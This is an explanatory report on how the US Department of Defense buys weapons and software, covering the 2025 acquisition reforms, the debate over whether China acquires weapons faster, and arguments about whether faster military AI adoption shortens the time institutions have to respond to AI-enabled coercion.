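# US defense acquisition timelines and the push to adopt military AI faster

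## How the US military buys weapons and software

The United States Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the title Department of War since September 2025, buys weapons, software and support services under a body of law and internal policy called defense acquisition. No single office decides what to buy. A new system must go through three separate processes before a pilot or soldier can use it. One defines what the forces need, another provides the funding, and the third covers contracting, testing and delivery. For the largest weapons, this takes more than a decade on average. A commercial AI model can reach military users far sooner, and successive administrations have tried to speed up the rest of the system too.

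### Needs, money and contracts

A requirement is an official statement of something the forces must be able to do. A program without an approved requirement has little claim to a budget. From 2003, the military's Joint Staff ran a common system for writing and approving requirements, and the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a group of senior officers, reviewed the important ones. Approval could take two years or more. In 2025, the Department of Defense memo *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* ended that system. It made each service responsible for its own requirements and narrowed the council's job to ranking each year the operational problems that the services share.

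The services have had to write replacement rules. The U.S. Air Force's *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process* (2026), issued in July, directs staff to describe problems and desired outcomes instead of a solution they already have in mind. It calls for quicker reviews but sets deadlines only for urgent combat needs, so it is unclear how long an ordinary requirement will now take.

The US military budgets on a calendar, through a system named for its four phases: planning, programming, budgeting and execution. The deputy secretary of defense manages it. The *Defense Primer* (2024) on the budget process, by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, traces the system to Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who introduced its first version in 1961.

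In the planning phase, the under secretary for policy turns the president's national strategy into guidance on what to invest in and what to give up. Each service and agency then drafts a five-year funding plan, called the program objective memorandum, and the Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation office reviews it. In the budgeting phase, the comptroller's staff turn the plan's first year into a detailed budget request, which normally goes to the White House budget office in December and to Congress in February. In the execution phase, the year of spending, officials compare results with the plan.

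Only Congress can release the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on appropriations cites the clause of the Constitution that forbids any withdrawal from the Treasury without a law, and Congress considers such laws every year. Congress, the White House, the comptroller and the services each need months for their part of the budget cycle, so it has to begin more than two years before the fiscal year starts on 1 October. A service that starts planning in mid-2026 is planning for the fiscal year that begins in October 2028.

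The long lead time lets the services compare a submarine with a satellite before committing to either, and it gives Congress a detailed proposal to accept or refuse. But it also means officials must specify an amount and a purpose for spending on things they do not yet understand. *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, argues that the process forces long-range funding commitments before a program has a sound case behind it. The process also rewards managers for committing money quickly, since another program may otherwise get it. This is a bigger problem for software than for ships, because nobody drafting a request in 2026 can say which AI model will be worth buying in late 2028.

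In March 2024, a commission created by Congress recommended that DoD replace the process with a simpler one that merges parts of the two middle phases and uses fewer documents. Congress then ordered a special team to oversee the recommendations, according to the Department of War's *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Reform*.

Program managers, most of them in the services, run acquisition itself under policy that an under secretary of defense writes. A senior official, the milestone decision authority, must approve a program's strategy at each major decision point. Acquisition varies more in length than the other two processes, from a few months for an urgent purchase of an existing product to well over a decade for a new aircraft or missile.

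### The six pathways

Until 2020, the full process for major weapons was the default, and managers buying something simpler had to justify skipping parts of it. In January of that year, DoD adopted the Adaptive Acquisition Framework, which offers six routes, each with its own reviews and paperwork. Managers choose the route that suits the product and may combine several.

Urgent capability acquisition serves forces in a current or imminent conflict and aims to deliver in under two years, mostly by buying or adapting existing products. The middle tier of acquisition is for prototypes that a program can build, or proven systems that it can field, within five years. Major capability acquisition is the traditional route, with formal milestones before technology development, engineering and production. Major defense acquisition programs, whose costs exceed a threshold set in law, usually take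 this route.

Programs on the software acquisition pathway release software in short, repeated cycles instead of delivering it all at once against fixed requirements. In March 2025 the defense secretary made this the preferred pathway for all software development, including the software inside weapons. The fifth pathway, defense business systems, covers administrative software such as payroll and accounting. For these systems, policy favors commercial products with as few changes as possible. The last pathway, acquisition of services, covers work such as maintenance or technical support.

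A program can follow either a linear or an iterative development method on almost any pathway. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) contrasts the two. In linear development, officials fix the requirements at the start, engineers develop hardware and software separately, and managers measure progress against a cost and schedule baseline set early. In iterative development, the team builds the simplest version that users would find worth having, lets them try it, and revises the requirements based on what works.

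DoD's Acquisition Transformation Strategy of November 2025 noted that no existing pathway suits what the military calls a kill chain, the linked sensors, networks and weapons that find a target and strike it. According to GAO, officials are considering a pathway that would use commercial products to build, test and deliver kill chains within 24 months of a demand from the field. Managers now mostly oversee programs one at a time, but the strategy would have them oversee whole portfolios of related systems.

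An acquisition pathway governs how DoD manages a program. Officials choose the type of contract separately. One type, called an "other transaction", lets them pay for a prototype outside the standard federal procurement rules.

### One drone, from request to unit

Suppose that early in 2027 an Air Force commander in the Pacific reports that jamming cuts the link between crews and their drones, causing the crews to lose track of mobile missile launchers. The commander wants a cheap drone that can recognize a launcher without its crew's help when the link fails.

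The commander first sends the request to the requirements staff, and much depends on which form the commander uses. If forces are under attack, or a threat is likely within 60 to 90 days, the commander can submit the request as an immediate or imminent combat need. Under U.S. Air Force guidance, the first version should then arrive within six months if the solution is simple or twelve if it is more complicated, and the full capability within eighteen. The approval covers only the requesting commander's region. After a year, or when the need ends, the service decides whether to keep the system there or use it more widely.

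This commander is not fighting a war, so the request goes through the standard process. Staff at the command responsible for such aircraft write a document listing the attributes the drone must have and the smaller set that is enough for a first delivery. A gatekeeper's office checks the document and sends it to a board of generals and senior civilians for comment. The staff respond to the comments, and an official approves the result. If the drone falls outside the Air Force's plan for its future force, its sponsors must first get approval for the need itself. If it is expensive enough to count as a major defense acquisition program, the law also requires a formal study of the alternatives.

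Meanwhile a small company has been building such a drone with research money, perhaps through an other transaction agreement. In September 2027 its prototype flies in an exercise and finds the launchers. The research office that paid for the drone should next hand it off to a program office that will buy it in quantity, but no program office is ready to do so. Congress appropriates research money and production money separately, and no production account includes this drone.

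The Air Force finished its funding plan for fiscal 2029 in the summer of 2027, a few weeks before the flight. The next plan, for fiscal 2030, closes in the summer of 2028. The request reaches the White House that December and Congress in February 2029. If Congress passes the budget on time, the money becomes available on 1 October 2029, 25 months after the successful flight. A large contractor can keep its engineers busy with other work for two years. A start-up with one product often cannot, and it may close, sell itself or turn to civilian customers.

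People in the field call this gap the valley of death. *Move Fast and Scale*, by Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary of defense until January 2025, and Aaron Sherman, her speechwriter, describes several such gaps. A map of the department's innovation system that Hicks ordered in 2021 showed that promising products failed at a number of hand-offs. Some failed between basic research and advanced development. Others never became a program of record, which has its own approved requirement and budget line. Still others became programs of record but never reached production on a useful scale. Hicks and Sherman consider the gap between a prototype and production at scale the hardest to close.

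They also grant that the valleys help when they narrow many ideas to the few that operators need most. A prototype that impresses visitors at an exercise may be hard to repair, or cost four times the estimate in production. But they complain that the present system eliminates good products along with bad ones, and that established suppliers survive it for reasons unrelated to quality.

The company's supporters in the Air Force can look for other ways to fund the drone. The service may shift small sums between accounts during the year, but larger transfers need approval from congressional committees. The new guidance also provides for an "emerging operational need", which lets a commander ask the service to reopen budget decisions when a new threat or technology appears. But the commander must rank the drone against every other gap on the list, and a program that already has funding may lose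 it. The people who run that program will object, and they will often have allies in Congress.

If the company survives to October 2029, a program manager chooses a pathway, perhaps the middle tier, and signs a production contract. Testers check whether the drone still finds launchers in rain, or when an enemy covers them with netting. Because the drone carries software and connects to military networks, it also needs an authority to operate, the formal security approval required to run software on a government network. Finally, the drone goes to the squadron, which needs trained crews, spare parts, mechanics, storage space and tactics for using the aircraft. The program reaches initial operational capability when a first unit can operate and maintain the drone in its minimum useful form. If nothing goes badly wrong, that might happen in early 2032, five years after the request and more than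 four after the prototype did what the commander had asked for.

### What a missing budget stops

The schedule above assumed that Congress would finish the budget by 1 October 2029, but it seldom finishes on time. When the fiscal year begins without a new budget, Congress usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that lets departments keep spending at about last year's rate. Hicks and Sherman write that DoD's money then largely stays where it was, "both in amounts and by line item". Unless Congress writes in an exception, DoD may not begin a new program, raise a production rate above last year's or sign a new multiyear purchase.

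The imaginary drone would be a new start, so its production contract would have to wait. If the drone were already in production, the factory could keep building it, but only at the old rate, even if the commander wanted more. Money budgeted for an older aircraft that the Air Force no longer needs would also have to stay in that aircraft's account.

Hicks and Sherman write that between 2011 and 2023, when they began their own reform effort, DoD spent nearly five years in total under continuing resolutions. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls fiscal 2025 the first year the military spent entirely under one. Hadley (2026), in *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*, reported that fiscal 2027 has also begun under a resolution, which freezes spending levels through 11 December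 2026. Programs due to start this year are on hold until December, according to Williams (2026), in *Space Force braces for stalled progress amid lack of full funding*.

Work that already has funding can continue under a continuing resolution. Golden Dome, the national missile defense project that President Trump announced in 2025, has kept moving this autumn on money that officials had already committed from a separate budget law, its deputy director said in DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), though she has an interest in saying so. Because funded work can continue, a continuing resolution probably holds back software less than hardware. A unit with a funded contract for an AI service can often receive a better model as an update, without needing a new program that the resolution would block.

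### Fielding lag, coercion and the time buffer

Fielding lag is the time between a capability becoming technically available and military units using it at scale. For the drone, it starts with the September 2027 flight and ends when many squadrons have the aircraft, some time after early 2032, when only one does. Statistics on weapon programs usually measure the time from a program's formal start to initial operational capability instead. A stealth bomber program may start years before anyone knows how to build the aircraft, so much of its delivery time is spent on invention. An AI model that a company already sells to the public has been invented before the military orders it, so nearly all the remaining delay is fielding lag.

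AI-enabled coercion means the use of AI to compel people or states by force, threat or surveillance, at home or abroad. A government might use a fleet of the imaginary drones to frighten a neighboring country into giving up territory. At home, software that identifies missile launchers could, with different training data, identify protest organizers, and a few officials could carry out surveillance that once took thousands of willing employees. The definition covers both lawful and unlawful uses because courts and legislatures have to decide which uses should be lawful.

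The time buffer is the period in which courts, legislatures and the public can respond before an AI capability becomes usable for coercion. It can start later and end earlier than the fielding lag, which is measured to use across the service. Outsiders cannot respond to a capability they have not heard of, so for a secret program the buffer starts late or never starts. The buffer can end early because coercion may not require use at scale. One squadron could be enough to threaten a small country, and one office with a good surveillance tool could be enough to threaten a city. Through the Air Force's urgent route, a few drones might be in use within six months of a request, while use across the service was still years away. That route is not limited to foreign wars. The headquarters that may file an urgent request include the one responsible for North America, and the guidance counts the consequences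 of a natural disaster as an immediate need.

The slow route is also relevant to the buffer because, at several hand-offs, people outside the program learn of the drone and can refuse it. They are a requirements board, the White House budget office, four congressional committees, a tester and a security official. Reformers who remove one of these hand-offs to save six months also remove a chance to refuse the drone. Whether this matters depends on whether anyone was using that chance, and for what.

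Faster adoption of military AI could leave courts, legislatures and the public less time to respond before AI can be used to coerce people or states. Many defense officials and analysts see slow adoption as the danger, because a rival that fields military AI sooner could do the coercing. Skeptics of rapid change expect military AI to spread slowly under any procurement rules, since armed forces must reorganize, retrain and gather data before a new tool is very useful. Others value the delay as a protection against abuse, because it gives institutions time to restrain a government before it can use new tools against its own people or other states.

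## The case that slow adoption is the greater danger

Reformers of defense acquisition argue mainly from deterrence. A government considering seizing an island, or frightening a neighbor into giving one up, compares its forces with those that could stop it. If its forces improve every few years and the defenders' do not, the expected losses from an attack eventually look acceptable, and a threat alone may be enough to gain the island. Reformers fear that slow procurement will let a rival reach that point before new defenses are in place.

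Taiwan is the usual example. According to a 2026 paper from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, China's leaders want to be able to take the island by 2027 and defeat an American attempt to stop them. The paper recommends putting production of "precise mass" (large numbers of cheap but accurate weapons) on a wartime footing at once and cutting the red tape around buying them. It acknowledges that the United States still leads in some advanced weapons, particularly undersea, but the worry is about quantity, because factories that expand only after a war starts will deliver too late.

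Hicks and Sherman give the same motive for Replicator, the drone initiative that Hicks launched in 2023. They add that moving quickly is harder in peacetime, because deterrence requires similar speed without the emergency money and shared sense of need that wars usually bring.

A second argument is that slow programs deliver obsolete systems. Major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, according to GAO. A program that began in 2014 and took that long would deliver this year, with requirements written by officials who had never seen a large language model. Unless officials revise those requirements, which adds delay for redesign, engineers must keep building for the conditions of 2014. GAO, which has no stake in selling weapons, also lists overly prescriptive requirements as a cause of delay and worries about adversaries that can adopt new technology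 quickly.

Nurkin and Konaev (2022), in *Eye to eye in AI*, applied this reasoning to military AI. They blamed slow adoption on bureaucracy, outdated contracting and a risk-averse culture, and warned that time was short, though they rejected the view that China had already won. But they also described AI systems as brittle when conditions change, and put safe and trusted development first among their recommendations.

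### The vehicles that reached Iraq quickly

Delay can also get people killed, and reformers' best evidence comes from Iraq. Roadside bombs were killing American troops in Humvees, light vehicles that gave little protection against a blast from below. Manufacturers already knew how to build the mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicle, a heavy truck whose V-shaped hull deflects such blasts. Robert Gates, then defense secretary, personally pushed to buy them, and DoD deployed tens of thousands. Hicks and Sherman write that casualties among US troops riding in these vehicles were about 75 percent lower than in Humvees.

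The harm from waiting for the vehicle depends on both that percentage and how often the enemy attacks. Suppose that bombs would kill or wound 40 people a month in Humvees and about 10 in the new vehicles. Each month of delay would then lead to about 30 more casualties, and a year would lead to about 360. When a program office spends a year refining its requirements, its cost and schedule reports don't include those casualties.

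GAO concluded in 2009 that the program succeeded because it used proven technology, kept requirements to a minimum, and produced, tested and fielded the vehicles at the same time. But Hicks and Sherman call the case an exception. They cite the Marine Corps' former program manager, who thought few other programs could count on such steady support from senior leaders and an almost unlimited budget. They also point out that the vehicle involved no emerging technology. The case therefore shows that DoD can buy an existing product quickly when its leaders insist, but it is weaker evidence that DoD can do the same with new inventions. A commercial AI model resembles the vehicle in that it already exists, though soldiers need more help to use it.

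### Support in both parties

Hicks served under President Biden. Pete Hegseth, President Trump's defense secretary, has rejected much of what that administration did, but he also wants weapons and software sooner. Mike Rogers and Adam Smith, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Armed Services Committee, introduced the SPEED Act. Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, introduced the FoRGED Act. According to the Ronald Reagan Institute, which grades the state of defense innovation each year, Wicker's bill would have let military commands in the field develop prototypes and buy equipment themselves.

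The two administrations disagree more about method. Hicks worked mostly within existing law, while Hegseth has targeted the rules and the oversight structure. Advisers on congressional matters had warned Hicks's team that nobody in Congress would find further reform compelling until DoD fully used the powers it already had. She and Sherman write that one team, which cleared obstacles for selected programs already under way, brought fielding forward by two to four years on average. That figure comes from their account of their own work, and the team chose programs that looked promising.

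This broad agreement is some evidence that the problem is real, but many who agree would also profit from the remedy. The Reagan Institute's advisory board includes executives from Boeing, Palantir and the drone maker Anduril, as well as investors in defense start-ups.

### What the 2025 reforms change

In April 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14265, directing the defense secretary to submit plans for reforming acquisition and its workforce, and to review internal rules for unnecessary ones to remove. The main response came on 7 November, when Hegseth spoke at the National War College and DoD published the memos listed in the U.S. Department of War's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform*. One memo ended the joint requirements system. Another renamed the Defense Acquisition System the Warfighting Acquisition System, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Highlighting Key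 Takeaways from the Pentagon Acquisition Transformation Strategy* (2025).

The first aim of the U.S. Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* is to field and update technology faster than adversaries do. The strategy also calls for more production capacity and directs officials to accept more risk and value speed above compliance. Some of its measures are aimed more at industry than at procedure. The number of prime contractors, the firms that lead big programs, has fallen from 51 after the Cold War to five. The department hopes that larger, longer-term orders will persuade more companies to invest in factories.

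The most important new official is the portfolio acquisition executive, who replaces the program executive officer. The program executive officer also oversaw a group of programs, but other people controlled much of what determined the programs' speed. The new executive is supposed to command a full team of specialists, adjust a system's features to meet a delivery date, and move money between programs.

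This could shorten the imaginary drone's 25-month wait for production money after its flight in September 2027. An executive in charge of all the Air Force's small drones might cut an older model that same autumn and use the money for a first batch. If the drone could not yet find launchers in heavy rain, the executive could accept it anyway and order an improved version later. DoD now tells its buyers to prefer equipment that arrives sooner, even if it misses some requirements. It also wants to replace the formal study of alternatives with experiments on real equipment, and to reduce the number of officials who oversee testing.

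Congress would have to agree to the strategy's plan to let managers move more money without its approval. Many reformers consider this flexibility the most important change. Major General Cameron Holt, then head of Air Force contracting, said in 2022 that other reforms would matter little if the funding system stayed the same.

Acquisition Talk's *China’s weapons acquisition cycle 5-6x faster than the United States* (2022), a blog post, raised a hard question about Holt's plan, though it was sympathetic to him: why should Congress debate the sum for each weapon if DoD can then spend much of it on something else? The post recalled a congressional complaint from 1971 that access to unspent funds had partly freed defense planners from tight fiscal control. An executive who could start buying the drone in 2027 would save two years partly by skipping the budget request through which Congress would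 have learned of it.

Congress put some of the reforms into law in the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which has a title on acquisition. According to GAO, the secretary must now ensure that the acquisition system delivers what the forces need quickly and as cheaply as is practicable. The secretary must also issue guidance on doing so, and the people who will use the equipment must take a direct part in trying it out. Other provisions support portfolio management, competition and commercial products. The statute makes these changes more durable than the executive order, which a later president could revoke without Congress.

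Few of the reform ideas are new. Schwartz (2026), an acquisition specialist writing for an association of government contractors, notes that DoD has already tried portfolio management, longer terms for program managers and better cost estimates. Policy already favored commercial products. Earlier reformers evidently saw many of the same faults, and their remedies did not work or did not last.

### Progress by late 2026

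The requirements reform has moved furthest, and the Air Force already works under its interim rules. The service has also begun replacing program executive officers with portfolio acquisition executives, which Eglin Air Force Base's *DAF puts acquisition on wartime footing* presents as one of the first in a series of steps. A January 2026 strategy memo set separate, faster targets for AI.

Much of the rest was unfinished in July, when GAO said DoD was still implementing both its own strategy and the new law. The kill-chain pathway was still only an idea. DoD had agreed to many of GAO's earlier recommendations on faster development but had not fully carried them out. Staffing is another obstacle. Under the reforms, acquisition staff are supposed to use more judgment and take more risks, but most of the programs GAO questioned reported workforce problems, and most were not replacing people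 who had left.

The Reagan Institute's 2026 grades show a similar gap between intention and delivery. It gave the government a B-minus for telling industry clearly what it wants and a D for turning innovation into military capability. Fifteen leading defense technology companies, including SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril, received 0.8 percent of Pentagon contract dollars in fiscal 2025. That was twice their share two years earlier, but still very small for a department that says it prefers new suppliers and commercial products.

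It is too early to judge the reforms by delivery times, since a major program that started under the new rules would be less than a year old. An expert writing in National Defense's *Experts Make Their Picks for Acquisition Reform Litmus Tests* (2026) suggests the right standard for later, which is whether the average program becomes much faster without help from senior leaders. Those leaders have already shown that they can force one urgent purchase through, as they did with mine-resistant vehicles.

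### Is China faster?

The deterrence argument depends on a rival that moves faster than the United States. The best-known figure comes from Holt, who told a conference in 2022 that China was "about five to six times faster than us in acquisition". He prefaced the claim with "anecdotally", and Acquisition Talk's account gives no data to support it. The qualification soon disappeared, and The War Zone's *China Acquiring New Weapons Five Times Faster Than U.S. Warns Top Official* presented the claim to a wider audience as sobering evidence.

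The figure does not hold, at least for major weapons. If American programs take 12 years, China would have to finish in two to two and a half to be five or six times as fast. Curriden (2023), in *The Chinese Acquisition Process*, told a congressional commission that China generally needs 10 to 15 years for a new large platform. Its Y-20 transport aircraft took about 17 years. The J-15, a fighter for its aircraft carriers, took 11 to 13 despite having very high priority. Chinese officials have sometimes rushed early research and then lost time in engineering and production. Curriden concluded that the two countries work on broadly similar timescales and that public information cannot show which is faster. Some programs, perhaps including a hypersonic missile, may have gone more quickly.

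Fiorelli (2025), in *Comparison of Defense Acquisition Efficiency in the United States and China*, compared one destroyer, one stealth fighter and one long-range missile from each country.

| System | Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyer | Ships launched per year, 2012–2022 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Stealth fighter | Aircraft per year over the first six years of service | 125.5 | 32.5 |
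| Long-range missile | Years from start to first successful test flight | 5.5 | 7 |

The first two rows measure production speed, and only the missile row measures development time. The American fighter total probably includes aircraft for allies. Fiorelli, a Marine captain who wrote the study as a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, also warns that missing Chinese data may bias the results in favor of the United States. Even so, none of the three comparisons shows a fivefold Chinese lead, which would be hard to miss. Holt had also claimed that China spends one dollar for every twenty that the United States spends on the same capability. But in Fiorelli's estimates, the American destroyer and missile cost about twice as much as their Chinese counterparts, and the two fighters cost nearly the same.

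Some of the disagreement may be about which endpoint to use when measuring acquisition time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Acquisition Boss* reported that William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief under Biden, envied the time China takes to get from a decision to a weapon "fielded in numbers". He thought China benefited from backing more competing technologies and from having fewer old weapons to maintain. A country can take as long as its rival to design a ship and then build twice as many. If China's advantage is in production, the United States needs to focus more on its shipyards and missile factories than on acquisition paperwork.

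Specialists have not settled the question. In *A Comparative Analysis of Choices and Trade-Offs*, Predd, Peters and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that the United States has modernized more slowly and propose to find out why by comparing pairs of programs. They suspect the main causes are choices about priorities, money and how much performance to give up for earlier delivery. So far they have published their method and hypotheses but no results.

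### How the Chinese military buys AI

Curriden's findings cover ships, aircraft and missiles, and he cautioned that they might not apply to software. For AI, the best recent evidence is *China’s Military AI Wish List* by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026). They collected more than 9,000 of the Chinese military's public requests for companies to bid on AI-related work in 2023 and 2024, and studied those that dealt with command, surveillance and targeting. Most of these had small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months.

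One Chinese military request was for software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for ways to find American ships and submarines, or for programs to help commanders decide what to attack. The military also wanted to recognize people by their faces and their walk, recover deleted data, and produce deepfakes. Some of these tools would serve internal security as well as war, so buying them quickly could also support coercion inside China.

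Many of the suppliers are new to defense work. China's large state-owned arms companies have struggled with this kind of technology. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes how the military draws on civilian AI companies instead. Probasco and colleagues think the public requests are so detailed because officials want to reach these companies. They conclude that China is experimenting widely and quickly, and that the United States should reform its own acquisition in response.

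China's three to six months should be compared with the time small software contracts take in the United States, not with the 12-year American average, because the collection contains no requests for major weapons. American offices can also move quickly on small software contracts. The Reagan Institute mentions a quantum technology project at the Defense Innovation Unit that went from award to execution in under six months. The requests show what the Chinese military wants, but not how many of the products worked or reached ordinary units, and they do not include classified purchases. They are good evidence that the Chinese military can start AI projects quickly, but they do not show how long it takes to field them.

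### Buying a weapon and being able to use it

Critics of the deterrence argument reply that buying equipment faster does little for an army until its people can operate it, repair it and combine it with everything else they have. China may be an example. Heath (2025), in *The Chinese Military’s Doubtful Combat Readiness*, agrees that the country has a large and impressive stock of weapons but doubts that its forces are ready to fight with them. In his view, their main task is still to keep the Communist Party in power. The AI requests fit this picture in one respect. According to Probasco and colleagues, the Chinese military values decision-support software partly because it sees weaknesses in its own officers. Such software may not make up for poor officers, since an officer who cannot judge a situation may also be unable to judge a program's advice about it.

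If Heath is right, the United States has more time than the purchasing figures imply. But coercion works through fear, and a government threatened by thousands of missiles cannot safely assume that their crews are badly trained. Heath also notes that in war games over Taiwan, Chinese forces often inflict heavy losses on the US forces that intervene. Coercion at home requires even less military skill, since an army that would perform poorly against another army can still use face recognition to find dissidents.

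The deterrence argument is fairly strong for equipment that would make an attack on Taiwan fail, such as missiles, cheap drones and defenses against Chinese sensors. It gives much less reason to hurry every purchase. Software for watching a civilian population would do little to stop a landing, but the 2025 reforms direct officials to accept more risk and move faster across the entire acquisition system.

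## The case that military AI will spread slowly whatever the rules say

Several scholars of military technology doubt acquisition reformers' general assumption that armed forces will change sooner if they can buy things sooner. These scholars regard purchasing rules as only one of many things that slow change. If they are right, the 2025 reforms will shorten the fielding lag by less than their supporters hope, and may also take away less of the time courts and legislatures have to respond.

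### Why new technology spreads slowly

Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, applied adoption-capacity theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organization has to change to use it. The cost is usually lower if civilian companies are developing the technology anyway. The change is harder if it alters what a force regards as its main job or threatens the standing of the people at the top, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

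His main example is the aircraft carrier, which Britain's Royal Navy invented in 1918. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, and at first it valued the carrier's planes mostly as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realized that a carrier could strike on its own as a mobile airfield. Even navies that understood this found carriers very hard to operate, and the Soviet Union tried for decades and failed.

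The theory gives a mixed forecast for AI. Algorithms are cheap to copy once written, and Horowitz finds that commercial technology generally spreads faster than purely military inventions such as stealth. Unless computing costs are very high, adoption should therefore depend mostly on how much a new tool disrupts the organization. A drone that makes pilots unnecessary disturbs far more senior officers than a program that summarizes intelligence reports, so it should spread more slowly.

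Inventing a technology first, as the Royal Navy did, brings little advantage to a country that cannot spread it through its forces. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) studied how long that spread took for electricity, a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has many uses and depends on changes in the things around it. Factory owners gained little from merely swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. The first industrial dynamo appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

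Armed forces were also slow to adopt new technology. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully. Captains objected because they had been masters of their own ships, and radio let people on land interfere. It took a world war, several acts of Congress and orders from President Wilson to overcome their resistance.

Military spending could not solve the problem either. Before the First World War, the Russian military trained scientists, paid for research and was the largest buyer of electricity. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few skilled people. At the battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only twenty-five telephones. The Germans listened in on Russian messages and captured 100,000 men.

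If AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the deep-learning advances of the early 2010s, Ding and Dafoe think its gestation period could last until around the 2050s. They caution that they studied only one case, and that the delay before new technologies bring benefits may be shrinking. Their date is also for AI's spread across a wide range of military uses. Some uses of a technology come much earlier, and one of these may be enough for coercion. In the war of 1870–71, for example, the French army turned electric searchlights on the Prussians besieging Paris, and other countries quickly copied the French.

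The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about AI across the whole economy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they distinguish deployment, which makes a tool available, from diffusion, which requires people to change how they work. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people almost at once. But nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to be gradual even if its capabilities advance rapidly, because habits, laws and organizations still have to change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan predicts that the transformation will take decades.

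The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because users' seemingly stubborn habit changed when the product did. In 2025 OpenAI released a version that chose automatically when to think for longer, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that their whole thesis could be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

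### Eight barriers

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) applies this argument to DoD in detail, using autonomous drones as a case study. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the research organization GovAI, drew on his own service and on interviews with people in DoD, the Ukrainian armed forces, defense companies and universities. He sorts the obstacles into eight kinds: technical, industrial, cultural, bureaucratic, political, testing, integration and oversight. Acquisition reform deals mainly with the bureaucratic kind.

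This method is better for finding barriers than for measuring them. Steckler chose cases that illustrate each barrier, so they cannot show how often it stops a program or how many months it usually adds. He also considers drones one of the hardest uses of AI, so delays to drones may be longer than delays to other uses.

Even a military with no rules would face technical problems. A drone that keeps working when its link is jammed, like the imaginary Air Force drone, needs a computer small and light enough to carry, and the best object-detection models perform roughly 30 percent worse on such computers than in the laboratory. The drone would also have to tell a working missile launcher from a wrecked one or a plywood decoy, perhaps through smoke. In Ukraine, AI guidance has helped many more drones reach their targets, but people still outperform the available autonomous systems, and the country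 trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

Industrial capacity limits how many drones the military can have, however good the software is. American manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals, and they pay workers about ten times as much as Ukrainian manufacturers do. They also compete with other industries for parts. Blue Water Autonomy, a start-up that builds uncrewed ships, needs engines from companies such as Caterpillar. AI data centers buy the same engines for their generators, so the boom in civilian AI is making these ships harder to build.

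Steckler illustrates cultural resistance with an Army program he took part in. In Iraq in 2006, a task force paired Apache attack helicopters with drones. Its commander recalls that missions succeeded up to 95 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent when the aircraft worked alone. In 2014 the Army began pairing Apaches with the Shadow, an older surveillance drone, under a single command. But it treated the drone as an extra sensor for the helicopter and gave little thought to what drones might do better. Two years later, the general in charge of the Army's aviation center warned that buying too many drones would "start taking away from manned platforms". Adoption-capacity theory predicts this kind of resistance from an organization built around pilots.

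The Shadow drone was slow to launch and could not handle wind and rain that the Apache helicopter could. Busy helicopter crews struggled with poorly connected equipment, and some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed to combat. The Army still kept the program going until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron the top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to pairing the two aircraft. Steckler blames a culture that rewards persistence and gives junior leaders few ways to report a failure.

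The soldiers who left the Shadow drone behind were probably right to do so. The Army had been slow to give drones a larger role, and was then slow to admit that it had chosen the wrong one. Faster purchasing would not have solved either problem, and might have left the Army with more Shadows.

Bureaucracy causes delay partly because officials respond to each failure with new rules, until staff have more reason to comply than to deliver. It also divides responsibility among offices. DoD bought the Switchblade, a small drone that explodes on its target, for Replicator, a program that had delivered hundreds of drones instead of thousands by its deadline. One program office managed the Switchblade's airframe and another managed its munition. The new portfolio acquisition executives should prevent such splits, but putting one office in charge does not guarantee speed. A single joint office has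 run the F-35 fighter program since 2001, yet it has had more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth.

DoD often faces political obstacles when it tries to retire old systems. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on one better able to survive jamming. The appropriations committees have repeatedly blocked the retirement because they are not satisfied with the plans for a replacement. Opposition also comes from outside government. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a military AI program, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

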